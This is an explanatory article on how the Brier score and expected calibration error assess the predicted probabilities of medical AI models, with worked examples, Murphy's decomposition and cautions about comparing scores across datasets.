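# The Brier score and expected calibration error in medical AI: what they measure and where they mislead

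## Predicted probabilities for clinical findings and what makes them good

The Brier score and the binned expected calibration error (ECE) each summarize the quality of a set of predicted probabilities in a single number. Medical researchers use both to evaluate artificial intelligence (AI) models that estimate how likely a patient is to have a disease now or to suffer some event later. The Brier score is the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome. Binned ECE is an average gap between predictions and observed frequencies. Judging how useful either number is requires knowing what the models output and how clinicians use it.

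### From model output to decision

A model that reads chest radiographs usually returns a predicted probability, a number between 0 and 1, for each finding it covers, rather than a diagnosis. *MultiCaRe-Thorax*, a 2026 benchmark of chest X-rays, covers 16 findings, so each image yields 16 probabilities. A model that reads the record of an intensive-care stay may return the probability that the patient dies. In *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*, Ozek, Mohan and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks on electrocardiograms (ECGs) to estimate the probability that the heart's main chamber pumps out 40% or less of its blood with each beat, a weakness that often causes no symptoms. They tested the model on 4,092 patients from three sites not used in training. Of these, 357 had the weakness, a prevalence (the share of patients in a dataset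 who have the finding) of 8.72%.

A clinician given only a yes or no cannot tell a 12% risk from a 90% one. Sometimes patients want the probability itself. A couple considering in vitro fertilisation will ask how likely a live birth is, and an estimate that is far too high gives them false hope. More often, clinicians use the probability to make a decision, and someone has to choose a decision threshold, the predicted probability at or above which a patient gets treatment or further tests.

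Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain the choice of a decision threshold with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Clinicians often use a threshold of 10% to decide between advanced and conservative surgery. If ten women who each have a 10% probability of cancer all have advanced surgery, on average one needed it and nine had a benign tumour. A surgeon who finds that trade just acceptable values the benefit to the one woman at nine times the harm to each of the others. Clinicians from several countries gave thresholds between 5% (up to 19 unnecessary operations for each necessary one) and 40% (three for every two). The threshold is therefore a medical judgement about harms and cannot be computed from the test data. This reasoning also assumes that about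 10% of women given a 10% probability have cancer.

### Discrimination, and what it leaves out

Most medical papers first report discrimination, which is how well the predictions rank patients with the finding above those without it. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a random patient with the finding gets a higher prediction than a random patient without it. The AUROC is 0.5 for a model that ranks no better than chance and 1 for a perfect ranking. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women, 434 had a malignant tumour and 460 a benign one, which gives 199,640 pairs of one woman from each group. The AUROC was 0.91, so the woman with cancer had the higher prediction in roughly 182,000 of those pairs.

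Van Calster and colleagues suggest a thought experiment in which every ADNEX probability is divided by 100. The AUROC stays at 0.91, because the division does not change which probability is larger in any of the 199,640 comparisons. But the model's advice at the 10% threshold becomes useless. The original model flagged 578 women for advanced surgery, 414 of whom had cancer, and missed 20 cancers. After the division, no probability can exceed 1%, so the model flags nobody and all 434 women with cancer are steered towards conservative surgery.

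Real models can rank patients well and still overestimate their risk. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes a comparison of two calculators of ten-year cardiovascular risk on 2 million British patients. The NICE Framingham model had an AUROC of 0.776 and QRISK2-2011 had 0.771, so Framingham ranked patients slightly better. But Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional threshold of 20%, it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while QRISK2, whose probabilities fitted the observed frequencies well, would select 110.

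Ranking patients correctly is enough for some uses, such as when a ward has time to review only the 10% of its patients at highest risk. The predicted probabilities must also be accurate when a decision threshold is chosen by weighing harms, or when a doctor tells a patient their predicted risk.

### Four levels of calibration

Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Of 100 patients with a prediction of 20%, about 20 should have the finding. Definitions of calibration vary in strictness, and Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues arranged those in use into four levels in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models* (2016).

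Mean calibration requires only that the average prediction equal the prevalence. The ECG model's average prediction was 28.4%, more than three times the prevalence of 8.72%. Ozek and colleagues attributed this to training the networks on extra copies of the rarer, positive cases and giving those cases more weight. They then recalibrated the model, which means adjusting its probabilities to fit observed frequencies. They used Platt scaling, a logistic regression that maps old predictions to new ones, and fitted it on a separate group of patients. The average prediction fell to 8.6%. The AUROC stayed at 0.878 because the mapping keeps patients in the same order. Mean calibration is a weak requirement, since a model that gave every patient a probability of 8.72% would also meet it.

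Weak calibration also requires that the predictions be, on the whole, neither too extreme nor too moderate. Statisticians check this with the calibration slope, which they get by regressing the outcome on the log odds of the predictions. A slope of 1 is ideal, and a slope below 1 means that high predictions are too high and low ones too low. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* (2026) reports on a model of death in intensive care that was recalibrated on one American database, MIMIC-IV, and tested on another, eICU-CRD. The calibration intercept, which measures over- or underestimation on the log-odds scale and is ideally 0, was −0.08, so the predictions were nearly right on average. But the slope was 0.72, which means that where the predictions put one patient's odds of dying at ten times another's, the real ratio was closer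 to five. The ranking was still of some use, since the tenth of stays with the highest predictions contained 40% of the deaths.

Moderate calibration requires the observed frequency to match each predicted probability, so that, for example, 30 in 100 patients with a prediction of 30% have the finding. A model can have a calibration slope near 1 and an intercept near 0 and still fail this requirement, because errors in different parts of the scale can offset one another. *Broad external validation of a multivariable risk prediction model for gastrointestinal malignancy* tested a model that estimates cancer risk in people with iron deficiency anaemia. Predictions up to about 17% matched the observed frequencies, but only about 20% of patients with a prediction of 30% had cancer.

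Strong calibration requires the predicted probability to match the observed proportion for every combination of patient characteristics in the model. Suppose 100 men and 100 women all get a prediction of 20%, and 10 of the men and 30 of the women turn out to have the finding. Overall, 40 of the 200 patients have it, or 20%, so moderate calibration holds at this value. But the prediction is double the observed proportion for men and a third below it for women. Van Calster and colleagues called strong calibration "utopic" in 2019, which seems fair because with even a dozen characteristics, most combinations occur in one patient or none. Researchers can instead check calibration separately in a few groups chosen in advance.

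### Why nobody can check one patient's probability

Even strong calibration describes groups, because patients who share every recorded characteristic are still a group. A scan or biopsy can show whether a single patient has the finding, but that result can't show whether her predicted probability of 20% was correct.

*The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) argues that a truly individual risk does not exist. A patient belongs to many groups, such as women of her age, women with a tumour of the same size, and women at the same hospital, and each group has its own frequency of cancer. The frequency that counts as her risk depends on which characteristics the modeller chose. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

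To measure how much such choices matter, the same authors trained 59,400 models of ovarian cancer risk, varying the statistical method, the way of measuring tumours, the hospital that supplied the training data and the random sample of patients. They applied every model to the same 100 women. When each training set had 10,000 synthetic patients, generated from real records, the average AUROC was above 0.9 and the average calibration barely differed from that of models trained with a single set of choices. But the estimates for any one woman varied widely. The range that held 95% of them was 39 percentage points wide on average, and 99 points for one woman. At a risk threshold of 10%, an average of 11% of the models would have led to the opposite advice from the majority for a given woman.

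Two models can do equally well by any measure of quality over the whole dataset and still give the same patient very different probabilities. According to Barreñada and colleagues, such models can be useful even so, because decisions based on them can improve outcomes across a population. But the disagreement leaves anyone judging predicted probabilities with two options. They can group patients and compare predictions with observed frequencies, as binned ECE does, or penalise each prediction for its distance from the outcome and average the penalties over many patients, as the Brier score does.

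### Reading a calibration plot

A calibration plot, or reliability diagram, shows predicted probability on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis, with a diagonal line marking perfect agreement. Researchers commonly make the plot by sorting patients into groups by prediction and plotting one point for each group. Suppose 200 patients have predictions between 10% and 20%, with an average of 15%. If 30 of them have the finding, the observed frequency is also 15% and the point is on the diagonal. If only 18 do, the frequency is 9% and the point is below the diagonal.

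The calibration curve falls below the diagonal where the model overestimates risk and above it where the model underestimates risk. The ECG model's curve ran below the diagonal before recalibration. The ADNEX curve ran almost entirely above it, and the 894 women had 23% more cancers than the model predicted. When predictions are too extreme, the curve is above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right.

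A calibration curve's departure from the diagonal matters less when few patients have predictions in that range. In the anaemia study, the curve left the diagonal at around 17%, but about 92% of patients had predictions below 17.5%, where the fit was good. Many plots include a small histogram along the bottom to show how the predictions are distributed.

The groups are a weak point because the plot's appearance changes with their number, which *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* describes as "typically arbitrary". Many statisticians prefer a smooth curve fitted through the individual patients, which avoids grouping but requires choosing a smoothing method. Both kinds of plot need many patients. In their 2019 article, Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without. At the prevalence in the ECG study, that would take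 about 2,300 patients.

A calibration plot can show that a model overestimates probabilities in one range and underestimates them in another, which no single number can show. For this reason, Van Calster and colleagues made the plot, with confidence intervals, their key tool for calibration in the 2024 guidance. But a plot is hard to fit in an abstract or use to rank twenty models, so researchers use a score for those purposes.

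### Where the two scores came from

The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, worried that forecasters learn to report whatever scores well instead of what they believe. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed a score under which a forecaster does best, on average, by stating an honest probability. His version ranged from 0 to 2 because it counted the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately. Medical papers normally count only the error for the event, so their scores range from 0 to 1. The 1950 paper also included a table comparing the predicted probabilities of 85 rain forecasts with the observed frequencies, which is in effect a calibration plot in table form.

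Binned ECE is much newer and comes from machine learning. Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht introduced it in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning* (2015). It spread after Guo, Pleiss and colleagues used it in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) to show that neural networks of the time were often overconfident.

Medical papers now routinely report the Brier score and expected calibration error (ECE) together. *Cardio-respiratory deep learning model to predict hospital admission*, a 2026 study of 118 emergency patients, reports a Brier score of 0.161 and an ECE of 0.094. The study had about 32 admissions, far fewer than the suggested minimum for a calibration curve. *Variable-aware representation, not relation typing, explains the performance of an event-graph model* reports that recalibration lowered ECE from 0.17–0.19 to 0.010–0.015 on the MIMIC-IV test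 sets, with Brier scores of 0.073–0.085 afterwards. In *GazeRIB*, Kittisut, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) trained chest X-ray models with recordings of where radiologists look. For telling normal from abnormal images, pooling the gaze of several readers lowered ECE from 0.142 to 0.069–0.080 and the Brier score from 0.103 to 0.085–0.087.

Some researchers also grade these scores. *Unveiling the gap in heart failure*, a Brazilian study from 2026, counts a Brier score below 0.15 as excellent calibration and an ECE below 0.05 as high accuracy. Kittisut and colleagues' own data give a reason to be careful with such grades. About 90% of their X-rays were abnormal. A predictor that ignores the image and gives every patient that same proportion as a probability cannot tell one patient from another, but it would meet both Brazilian cut-offs. Its ECE would be exactly 0 and its Brier score 0.087, which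 is about as good as the best of their trained models.

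## How the Brier score is computed and what it rewards

A predictor that ignores the image can earn a Brier score of 0.087 on a set of X-rays that are mostly abnormal, and the formula shows how. For one finding in N patients, let pᵢ be the predicted probability for patient i, and let yᵢ be 1 if that patient has the finding and 0 if not. Then

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score is the average of the patients' squared errors, each between 0 and 1, and lower scores are better. If a model predicts a 0.9 probability of an abnormal X-ray for everyone, the squared error is 0.01 for a patient whose X-ray is abnormal and 0.81 for one whose X-ray is normal. If nine in ten patients have abnormal X-rays, the score is 0.09.

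The documentation for *brier_score_loss*, a function in the Python library scikit-learn, gives an example with four cases. The event occurred in two of them, which had predicted probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8, and did not occur in the other two, which had 0.1 and 0.3. The squared errors are 0.01, 0.04, 0.01 and 0.09, and the Brier score is their mean, 0.0375. Rounding the predictions to yes or no at 0.5 makes all four correct and lowers the score to 0. Prati and Johari (2026) prove in *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* that the Brier score of yes-or-no predictions is the error rate. Rounding first therefore discards the information about confidence that the score is meant to use.

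### The expected score for one patient

Suppose a patient's true probability of having the finding is q. Since a truly individual risk may not exist, q is best read as the frequency of the finding among all patients who share the information given to the model. The model predicts p. With probability q the patient has the finding, and the squared error is (1 − p)². With probability 1 − q she does not, and it is p². The expected score is

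q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q

Adding and subtracting q² gives a more useful form:

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The first term doesn't contain p, so no prediction can change it. The second is 0 when p equals q and positive for any other prediction. The expected score is therefore lowest only when the prediction equals the true probability.

A score is proper if predicting the true probabilities gives the best expected value, and strictly proper if no other predictions do as well. The Brier score is strictly proper, whereas the AUROC is only proper, because dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 leaves the AUROC at 0.91. The same change would raise the Brier score to at least 0.475, since each of the 434 women with cancer would have a squared error of at least 0.98. Predicting 50% for every woman would give a Brier score of 0.25.

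The Brier score rewards predicting the true probability because it squares the difference between prediction and outcome. If it used the plain distance instead, the expected penalty would be q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. For a patient with a true probability of 20%, that is 0.2 + 0.6p, which is lowest at p = 0, so a modeller could improve the score by predicting zero risk for every such patient. Kolassa, in *The Brier score and its decomposition*, also notes that absolute errors reward predictions of 0 and 1. Brier wrote that, under the squared version, a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them was "fooling nobody but himself".

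Improper measures can mislead in practice. When Van Calster and colleagues recalibrated ADNEX on the 894 women, the probabilities fitted the data better and every strictly proper measure improved, but most of the improper summary measures of classification got worse.

### What the formula implies about good and bad scores

Even a model that predicts every patient's true probability will usually have an expected Brier score above 0. If the true probability is 20% and the model predicts 20%, the expected score is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The expected score can be 0 only if every patient's true probability is 0 or 1. In *On misconceptions about the Brier score in binary prediction models*, Hoessly (2026) therefore treats an observed score of 0 as a reason to suspect an error in the model or the data.

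Small errors add little to the expected Brier score. A prediction that is off by 0.1 adds 0.01, whether the true probability is 20% or 50%, while an error of 0.3 adds 0.09, nine times as much. Overestimates and underestimates of the same size add the same amount, which some clinicians will find odd. Hoessly gives the example of an event with a true probability of 10%. A model that predicts 0 has an expected score of 0.10, and one that predicts 25% has 0.1125. The first model gets the better, lower score because its prediction is closer to 10%, even though it rules out an event that happens to one patient in ten.

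These points apply to expected scores. On an actual test set, chance also affects the score, and if the set is small, the worse of two models can come out ahead. In simulations for Hoessly's 2025 preprint of the same paper, the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1. With 1,000 patients, perfect predictions had a median Brier score of 0.167, and 95% of the runs fell between 0.154 and 0.179. With 300 patients, that range widened to 0.144–0.190. Predictions with random errors of up to 0.2 had a median of 0.179, well inside that range.

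### Murphy's decomposition

The Brier score combines several quantities in one number, and in 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to separate them. His derivation was long, but a shorter one starts from the formula for one patient.

Suppose the model issues only a few distinct predictions. Let nₖ patients receive the prediction pₖ, and let oₖ be the observed frequency of the finding among them. Their average squared error is oₖ(1 − pₖ)² + (1 − oₖ)pₖ². This is the earlier expression with the observed frequency in place of q, so it equals

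(pₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ)

Averaging the first part over all patients gives the reliability term. The second part is the variation in outcomes that remains among patients with the same prediction. To split it further, write ō for the prevalence. The total variation in outcomes is ō(1 − ō), and it has two sources, differences between the groups and differences within them. The variation within groups is therefore the total minus the variation between groups. *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026) derives the result in these two steps, and credits the first to Sanders, an earlier author. The result is

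Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

where

- reliability = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(pₖ − oₖ)²
- resolution = (1/N) × Σ nₖ(oₖ − ō)²
- uncertainty = ō(1 − ō)

Reliability measures miscalibration, so a high value is bad despite the name. A value of 0 means that the observed frequency matched the prediction in every group. Reliability helps a clinician judge whether she can take a prediction of 40% at face value.

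Resolution is high when patients with different predictions have the finding at different rates. If it is near 0, patients with high predictions have the finding about as often as those with low ones, and the clinician might as well use the prevalence. In the earlier example, the men and women all had a prediction of 20%. Reliability was 0 because 40 of the 200 patients had the finding, resolution was 0 because every prediction was the same, and the Brier score was 0.16. A model that gave the men 10% and the women 30% would still have a reliability of 0, but its resolution would be 0.01 and its Brier score 0.15. The Brier score can thus reflect a failure of strong calibration that a calibration plot for the whole group would not show.

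Uncertainty depends only on the prevalence in the test set, so no model can change it. It peaks at 0.25 when half the patients have the finding. This dependence on prevalence is one reason not to compare Brier scores across datasets.

Problems with the first two terms, reliability and resolution, need different remedies. Zhu and Ebert, who work on weather forecast verification, point out that a statistical correction can in principle always repair reliability but cannot improve resolution. A hospital that finds poor reliability can recalibrate the model on its own patients. If resolution is poor, the hospital usually needs a better model or more information about each patient.

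Reliability and resolution are both visible on a calibration plot. *Computerized prediction of intensive care unit discharge after cardiac surgery* describes reliability as the mean squared distance from the curve to the diagonal, and resolution as the mean squared distance from the curve to a horizontal line at the prevalence. In 499 patients, predictions from EuroSCORE, an existing risk score for heart surgery, had a Brier score above 0.25. Predicting the prevalence for every patient would have scored better, because its Brier score equals the uncertainty term, which cannot exceed 0.25.

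### A worked example with 1,000 radiographs

The table uses a hypothetical set of 1,000 chest radiographs, 86 of which show a finding, and a model that outputs only four different probabilities. The last three columns contain sums over the images in each row, and dividing their totals by 1,000 gives the Brier score and its terms.

| Prediction | Radiographs | With the finding | Observed frequency | Squared error | Reliability | Resolution |
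|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 700 | 14 | 0.02 | 13.72 | 0.00 | 3.049 |
| 0.10 | 200 | 30 | 0.15 | 26.00 | 0.50 | 0.819 |
| 0.40 | 60 | 18 | 0.30 | 13.20 | 0.60 | 2.748 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 11.20 | 1.60 | 10.568 |
| All | 1,000 | 86 | 0.086 | 64.12 | 2.70 | 17.184 |

In the second row, for example, the 30 images with the finding add 0.9² = 0.81 each and the 170 without it add 0.1² = 0.01 each, for a total of 26.00. The Brier score across all rows is 0.0641. Reliability is 0.0027, resolution is 0.0172 and uncertainty is 0.086 × 0.914 = 0.0786. Reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty gives the same score, 0.0027 − 0.0172 + 0.0786 = 0.0641.

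The average prediction is 9.0% and the prevalence is 8.6%, so a test of mean calibration would show almost no error. But the model underestimates the risk at 0.10 and overestimates it at 0.40 and 0.80. Squaring these gaps keeps them from cancelling. Averaging their absolute values instead gives a binned ECE of 0.024.

The 700 images with a prediction of 0.02 are perfectly calibrated, yet they contribute 13.72 of the 64.12, or 21% of the score. Nearly all of that (13.45) comes from the 14 patients who had the finding despite a correct estimate of low risk. The 40 images at 0.80 have the worst calibration, since only 60% of them show the finding. That frequency is still so far above the prevalence that these images supply more than 60% of the resolution. A radiologist who reads them first will find the abnormality in most of them, even though the stated probability is too high.

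*Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition* (Siegert, 2017) gives a more memorable way to get the same terms. Recalibrating the model by replacing each prediction with the observed frequency in its group changes 0.10 to 0.15, 0.40 to 0.30 and 0.80 to 0.60, and lowers the score from 0.0641 to 0.0614. Reliability is this decrease, 0.0641 − 0.0614 = 0.0027. Resolution is the difference between the score of a model that predicts the prevalence for everyone and the score of the recalibrated model, 0.0786 − 0.0614 = 0.0172.

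So recalibration could lower this model's score by about 4% at most. Even that figure is slightly too high, because the recalibrated predictions are tested on the same images used to compute the observed frequencies. Bröcker, in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts* (2012), warns that decompositions computed on a sample overstate what recalibration can achieve.

Chance also inflates the reliability and resolution terms. Observed frequencies in small groups vary randomly around the true ones, and the usual formulas count this variation as both miscalibration and separation between groups. Siegert (2013), in *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition*, simulated 100 datasets of 250 forecasts each and found that these formulas overstated reliability and resolution by about 0.003 each, roughly a tenth of their true values. A correction by Ferro and Fricker removed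 most of this bias. For the radiographs, it lowers reliability from 0.0027 to 0.0021.

### The scaled Brier score

A Brier score of 0.0641 means little until one knows that predicting the prevalence for everyone would score 0.0786. The scaled Brier score builds in that comparison:

scaled Brier score = 1 − (Brier score ÷ uncertainty)

For the radiographs, the Brier skill score, also called the index of prediction accuracy, is 1 − 0.0641/0.0786 = 0.18. This means the model's mean squared error is 18% lower than that of a model that doesn't use the images. A model would score 1 only if it predicted 1 for every patient with the finding and 0 for everyone else.

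Brier compared the forecasts in his own example with a constant forecast. It rained on 3 of the 10 occasions, and the forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, which gives twice the value of the usual binary Brier score. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every time would have scored 0.42, so the scaled score of the forecasts is 0.55 (1 − 0.19/0.42).

The radiograph model's Brier skill score of 0.18 is close to the 0.22 it would reach with perfect recalibration. Only better separation of patients with and without the condition could raise it further. A predictor that gives every X-ray a 90% probability has a skill score of exactly 0 if the prevalence is 90%, which is a fairer measure of its performance than its low Brier score.

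The scaled score also equals resolution minus reliability, divided by uncertainty, so it is negative whenever reliability exceeds resolution. In Siegert's 2013 simulation, six equally common groups of events had true probabilities of 5%, 15%, 25%, 35%, 45% and 55%. The forecasts were exactly right for the first five groups but were 100% instead of 55% for the sixth. Reliability was 0.034 and resolution 0.029. Overconfidence in one group out of six was enough to make the forecasts worse, by this measure, than always forecasting the average probability of 30%.

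### When every prediction is different

Murphy's decomposition is exact when the predictions take a few distinct values and each value forms its own group. Most medical AI models return continuous predictions, so each patient may have a unique one. Each group then holds one patient, and its observed frequency is 0 or 1. Reliability then equals the Brier score and resolution equals uncertainty, so the decomposition is still correct but uninformative.

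The usual remedy is to sort the predictions into bins. Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe, in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition* (2008), showed that the three terms then no longer add up to the Brier score. Two more are needed, one for how much the predictions vary within each bin and one for how closely they track the outcomes there. In their example of 4,928 sea temperature forecasts with a Brier score of 0.19, the sum of the three usual terms exceeded the score by up to 25% when there were few bins. Stephenson and colleagues add the two extra terms to resolution, arguing that recalibration can't easily remove them. Siegert's difference method adds them to reliability instead. Two papers can therefore report different reliability and resolution for the same predictions while both following published methods.

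The other remedy, used in *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers*, is to fit a curve by isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting step function that never decreases as the prediction rises. The steps replace the bins, so the analyst doesn't have to choose them. The three terms combine to give exactly the Brier score, and the two that depend on the model cannot be negative. When the observed frequencies already rise with the predictions, as they do for the radiographs, the result is the same as Murphy's decomposition.

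An example in that paper shows why the split is useful. Four methods forecast rain in Niamey, Niger, on 92 days. The European weather centre's ensemble had the worst Brier score, 0.266, which was worse than the 0.244 from forecasting the average frequency of rain every day. But miscalibration contributed 0.066 of its score, and its resolution of 0.044 was the second best of the four. After recalibration on the same days, its score would be 0.200, better than two of the other three methods even if those were recalibrated too. Someone choosing a model by Brier score alone would have rejected the ensemble, although its main fault could be corrected. The size of that gain is uncertain, though, with only 92 days of data.

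### Confident errors and log loss

Log loss is the other strictly proper score in common use, and developers often train neural networks by minimising it. The penalty is −ln(p) for a patient who has the finding and −ln(1 − p) for one who does not. Bröcker proved in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) that every proper score splits into reliability, resolution and uncertainty terms, as the Brier score does, so log loss has its own version of each.

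The two scores differ most in how they treat a confident mistake. For a patient who has the finding, the penalties are:

| Prediction | Squared error | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 2.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.980 | 4.61 |
| 0.001 | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0 | 1 | infinite |

The Brier penalty for a single prediction cannot exceed 1, while log loss has no upper limit. Suppose the radiograph model had given its 700 low-risk patients a probability of 0.1% instead of 2%. The Brier score would rise only from 0.0641 to 0.0644, while log loss would rise by 13%, from 0.225 to 0.253. The Brier score is therefore poorly suited to a team that wants to use a model to rule out disease, because that team has good reason to care about the difference between a risk of 1 in 50 and 1 in 1,000.

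Log loss has the opposite weakness, because a single event that was given a probability of 0 makes it infinite, however good the other predictions are. In Kolassa's worked example of 64 predictions, the forecaster gave eight events a probability of 0 and two of them happened. The log loss is infinite, while the Brier score is 0.199, against 0.249 for predicting the average every time. In a medical dataset, an infinite log loss may be the result of one mislabeled patient. One wrong label can change the Brier score by at most 1/N, which is an advantage when the labels are doubtful.

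### Several exclusive classes

Some models choose between classes that exclude one another, such as bacterial pneumonia, viral pneumonia and no pneumonia. Brier's original formula covers this case. For each patient, take the squared error for every class and add them up, then average the sums over patients:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ Σ꜀ (pᵢ꜀ − yᵢ꜀)²

Here pᵢ꜀ is the predicted probability that patient i belongs to class c, and yᵢ꜀ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose a model gives a patient a probability of 0.7 for bacterial pneumonia, 0.2 for viral pneumonia and 0.1 for no pneumonia, and the patient has viral pneumonia. The squared errors are 0.49, 0.64 and 0.01, which add up to 1.14. The maximum is 2, which occurs when the model gives a wrong class a probability of 1.

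With two classes, this formula gives scores on the doubled scale, so the radiograph model would score 0.128 instead of 0.0641. Software may mix the two scales. By default, scikit-learn reports two-class scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and scores for three or more classes on a scale from 0 to 2. Since version 1.7, it has had a setting that puts both on the scale from 0 to 1. Prati and Johari instead divide by the number of classes, which would turn the 1.14 into 0.38.

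To interpret a multiclass Brier score of 0.30, a reader has to know which formula produced it, because the formulas differ by a constant factor. The scaled score avoids this problem if the model's score and the reference score use the same formula, since the factor then cancels. The multiclass version also requires probabilities that add up to 1. The probabilities for the 16 findings in a chest X-ray benchmark don't have to, because one patient can have several findings, so each finding needs its own Brier score.

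## Why Brier scores from different datasets cannot be compared

A Brier score depends on both the model and the patients, and often more on the patients. If one paper reports a Brier score of 0.06 and another reports 0.17, the model with the lower score is not necessarily better, even if both papers use the same formula.

### Prevalence sets the scale

A model that gives every patient a probability equal to the prevalence, π, has a Brier score of π(1 − π), the uncertainty term of the decomposition. This comes to 0.25 at a prevalence of 50%, 0.09 at 10% and 0.0099 at 1%. (Van Calster and colleagues print 0.09 for a prevalence of 1% in the preprint of their 2024 guidance, but that is the value for 10%.)

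A low score on a rare finding is therefore weak evidence that a model can tell which patients have it. Take 10,000 patients, 100 of whom have the finding. A model that predicts 1% for everyone scores 0.0099. A second model gives 500 patients a probability of 10%, and 50 of them have the finding. It gives the other 9,500 patients about 0.5%, which matches the 50 cases among them. The second model has located half the cases in a twentieth of the patients, yet it scores 0.0095, and both scores round to 0.01.

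Prati and Johari suggest reporting the mean squared error separately for patients with and without the finding. For the 1,000 radiographs in the worked example, the errors are 0.525 for the 86 images with the finding and 0.021 for the other 914. Weighting them by prevalence gives the Brier score of 0.0641. At a clinic where half the images show the finding, the same two errors would give a Brier score of 0.273, which is worse than predicting 50% for everyone.

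The separate figures stay the same between clinics only if patients with the finding are similar in both places, and so are patients without it. They are also not proper scores, since a model that predicts 1 for everyone gets a perfect score among patients with the finding. Prati and Johari also propose adding the two figures, but the sum is still not a proper score. At a prevalence of 1%, the sum is lowest when a patient with a true probability of 1% gets a prediction of 50%.

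In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026) tested a chest X-ray model called CheXficient on tuberculosis detection across several datasets, without changing the model or its text prompts. The last two columns of the table are calculated from their counts and scores.

| Dataset | Images with tuberculosis | Brier score | Score for predicting the prevalence | Scaled Brier score |
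|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen | 50.8% | 0.197 | 0.250 | 0.21 |
| Montgomery | 42.0% | 0.133 | 0.244 | 0.45 |
| TBX11K validation | 11.1% | 0.099 | 0.099 | 0.00 |
| VinDr-CXR | 5.5% | 0.075 | 0.052 | −0.45 |

CheXficient gets its best Brier score on VinDr-CXR, even though a constant prediction of 5.5% would have scored much better there. The model's outputs are uncalibrated similarity scores, so poor results are not very surprising, but the falling prevalence hid them in the Brier scores.

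### Equal prevalence is not enough

According to Hoessly, restricting comparisons to datasets with similar prevalence, as some researchers have recommended, is one of the misreadings of the Brier score. In the 2026 paper, Hoessly lists five mistaken beliefs: that a score of 0 means a perfect model, that the model with the lower score is always better, that a low score shows good calibration, that a score near π(1 − π) means a useless model, and that reasonable predictions cannot score worse than π(1 − π).

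Hoessly tested these beliefs by simulation. In each of 5,000 runs per setting, Hoessly assigned a true probability to each of 300 or 1,000 patients, drew their outcomes at random from those probabilities, and scored a set of predictions. Some true probabilities came from standard mathematical distributions, and others from regression models of smoking and osteoporosis fitted to an American health survey. Because the true probabilities were known, Hoessly could score a perfect model, which no real study can do. The perfect models had median scores between 0.054 and 0.200 in the main comparison, so the belief about 0 is wrong.

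The perfect smoking model had a median Brier score of 0.168, while an osteoporosis model that added 0.1 to every true probability had a median of 0.064. About 26% of people in the survey data smoked and 7% had osteoporosis. The osteoporosis model therefore predicted an average risk more than twice the true one, but anyone ranking the two models by Brier score would have chosen it.

That comparison involves two different prevalences, but Hoessly also reports two settings in which half the patients have the event on average. In the one described earlier, the true probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, the predictions had random errors of up to 0.2, and the median score was 0.179. In the other, the true probabilities clustered around 50% and the predictions were perfect, yet the median score was worse, at 0.200.

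The reason is that a perfect model's expected score is the average of q(1 − q) over the patients' true probabilities q, which works out as

π(1 − π) − variance of the true probabilities

The variance is 0.083 for the evenly spread probabilities and 0.050 for the clustered ones, so the best possible scores are 0.167 and 0.200. A perfect model scores 0.25 if every patient has a true probability of 50%, and 0 if half the patients have a true probability of 0% and the other half 100%. All of these populations have the same prevalence, 50%.

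This variance depends on case mix, meaning which kinds of patients are in the dataset. A screening programme may see many people who are plainly healthy and a few who are plainly ill, whereas a specialist clinic sees patients whose own doctors could not decide whether they were ill. Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, used earlier discharge notes to estimate each patient's risk before the X-ray. For fluid in the lungs, the model's AUROC was 0.90 in the quarter of patients with the lowest prior risk and 0.81 in the quarter with the highest. When they matched patients with and without a collapsed lung on prior risk, the AUROC for that finding fell from 0.88 to 0.72. Their calibration metrics appeared to follow the same trend.

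A dataset's Brier score is the average of its subgroups' scores, weighted by size, as *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) shows in a short derivation. If a model scores 0.05 on outpatients and 0.20 on inpatients, it scores 0.065 on a dataset with 10% inpatients and 0.125 on one with 50%, even though its score for each group is the same in both datasets.

### A low score does not prove calibration

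The biased osteoporosis model scored 0.064 even though it overestimated every patient's risk. In Hoessly's example with evenly spread true probabilities, one set of predictions was 0.1 too high for every patient. In another set, each prediction was 0.1 too high or 0.1 too low at random. With 1,000 patients, both sets had a median Brier score of 0.176, compared with 0.166 for predictions equal to the true probabilities.

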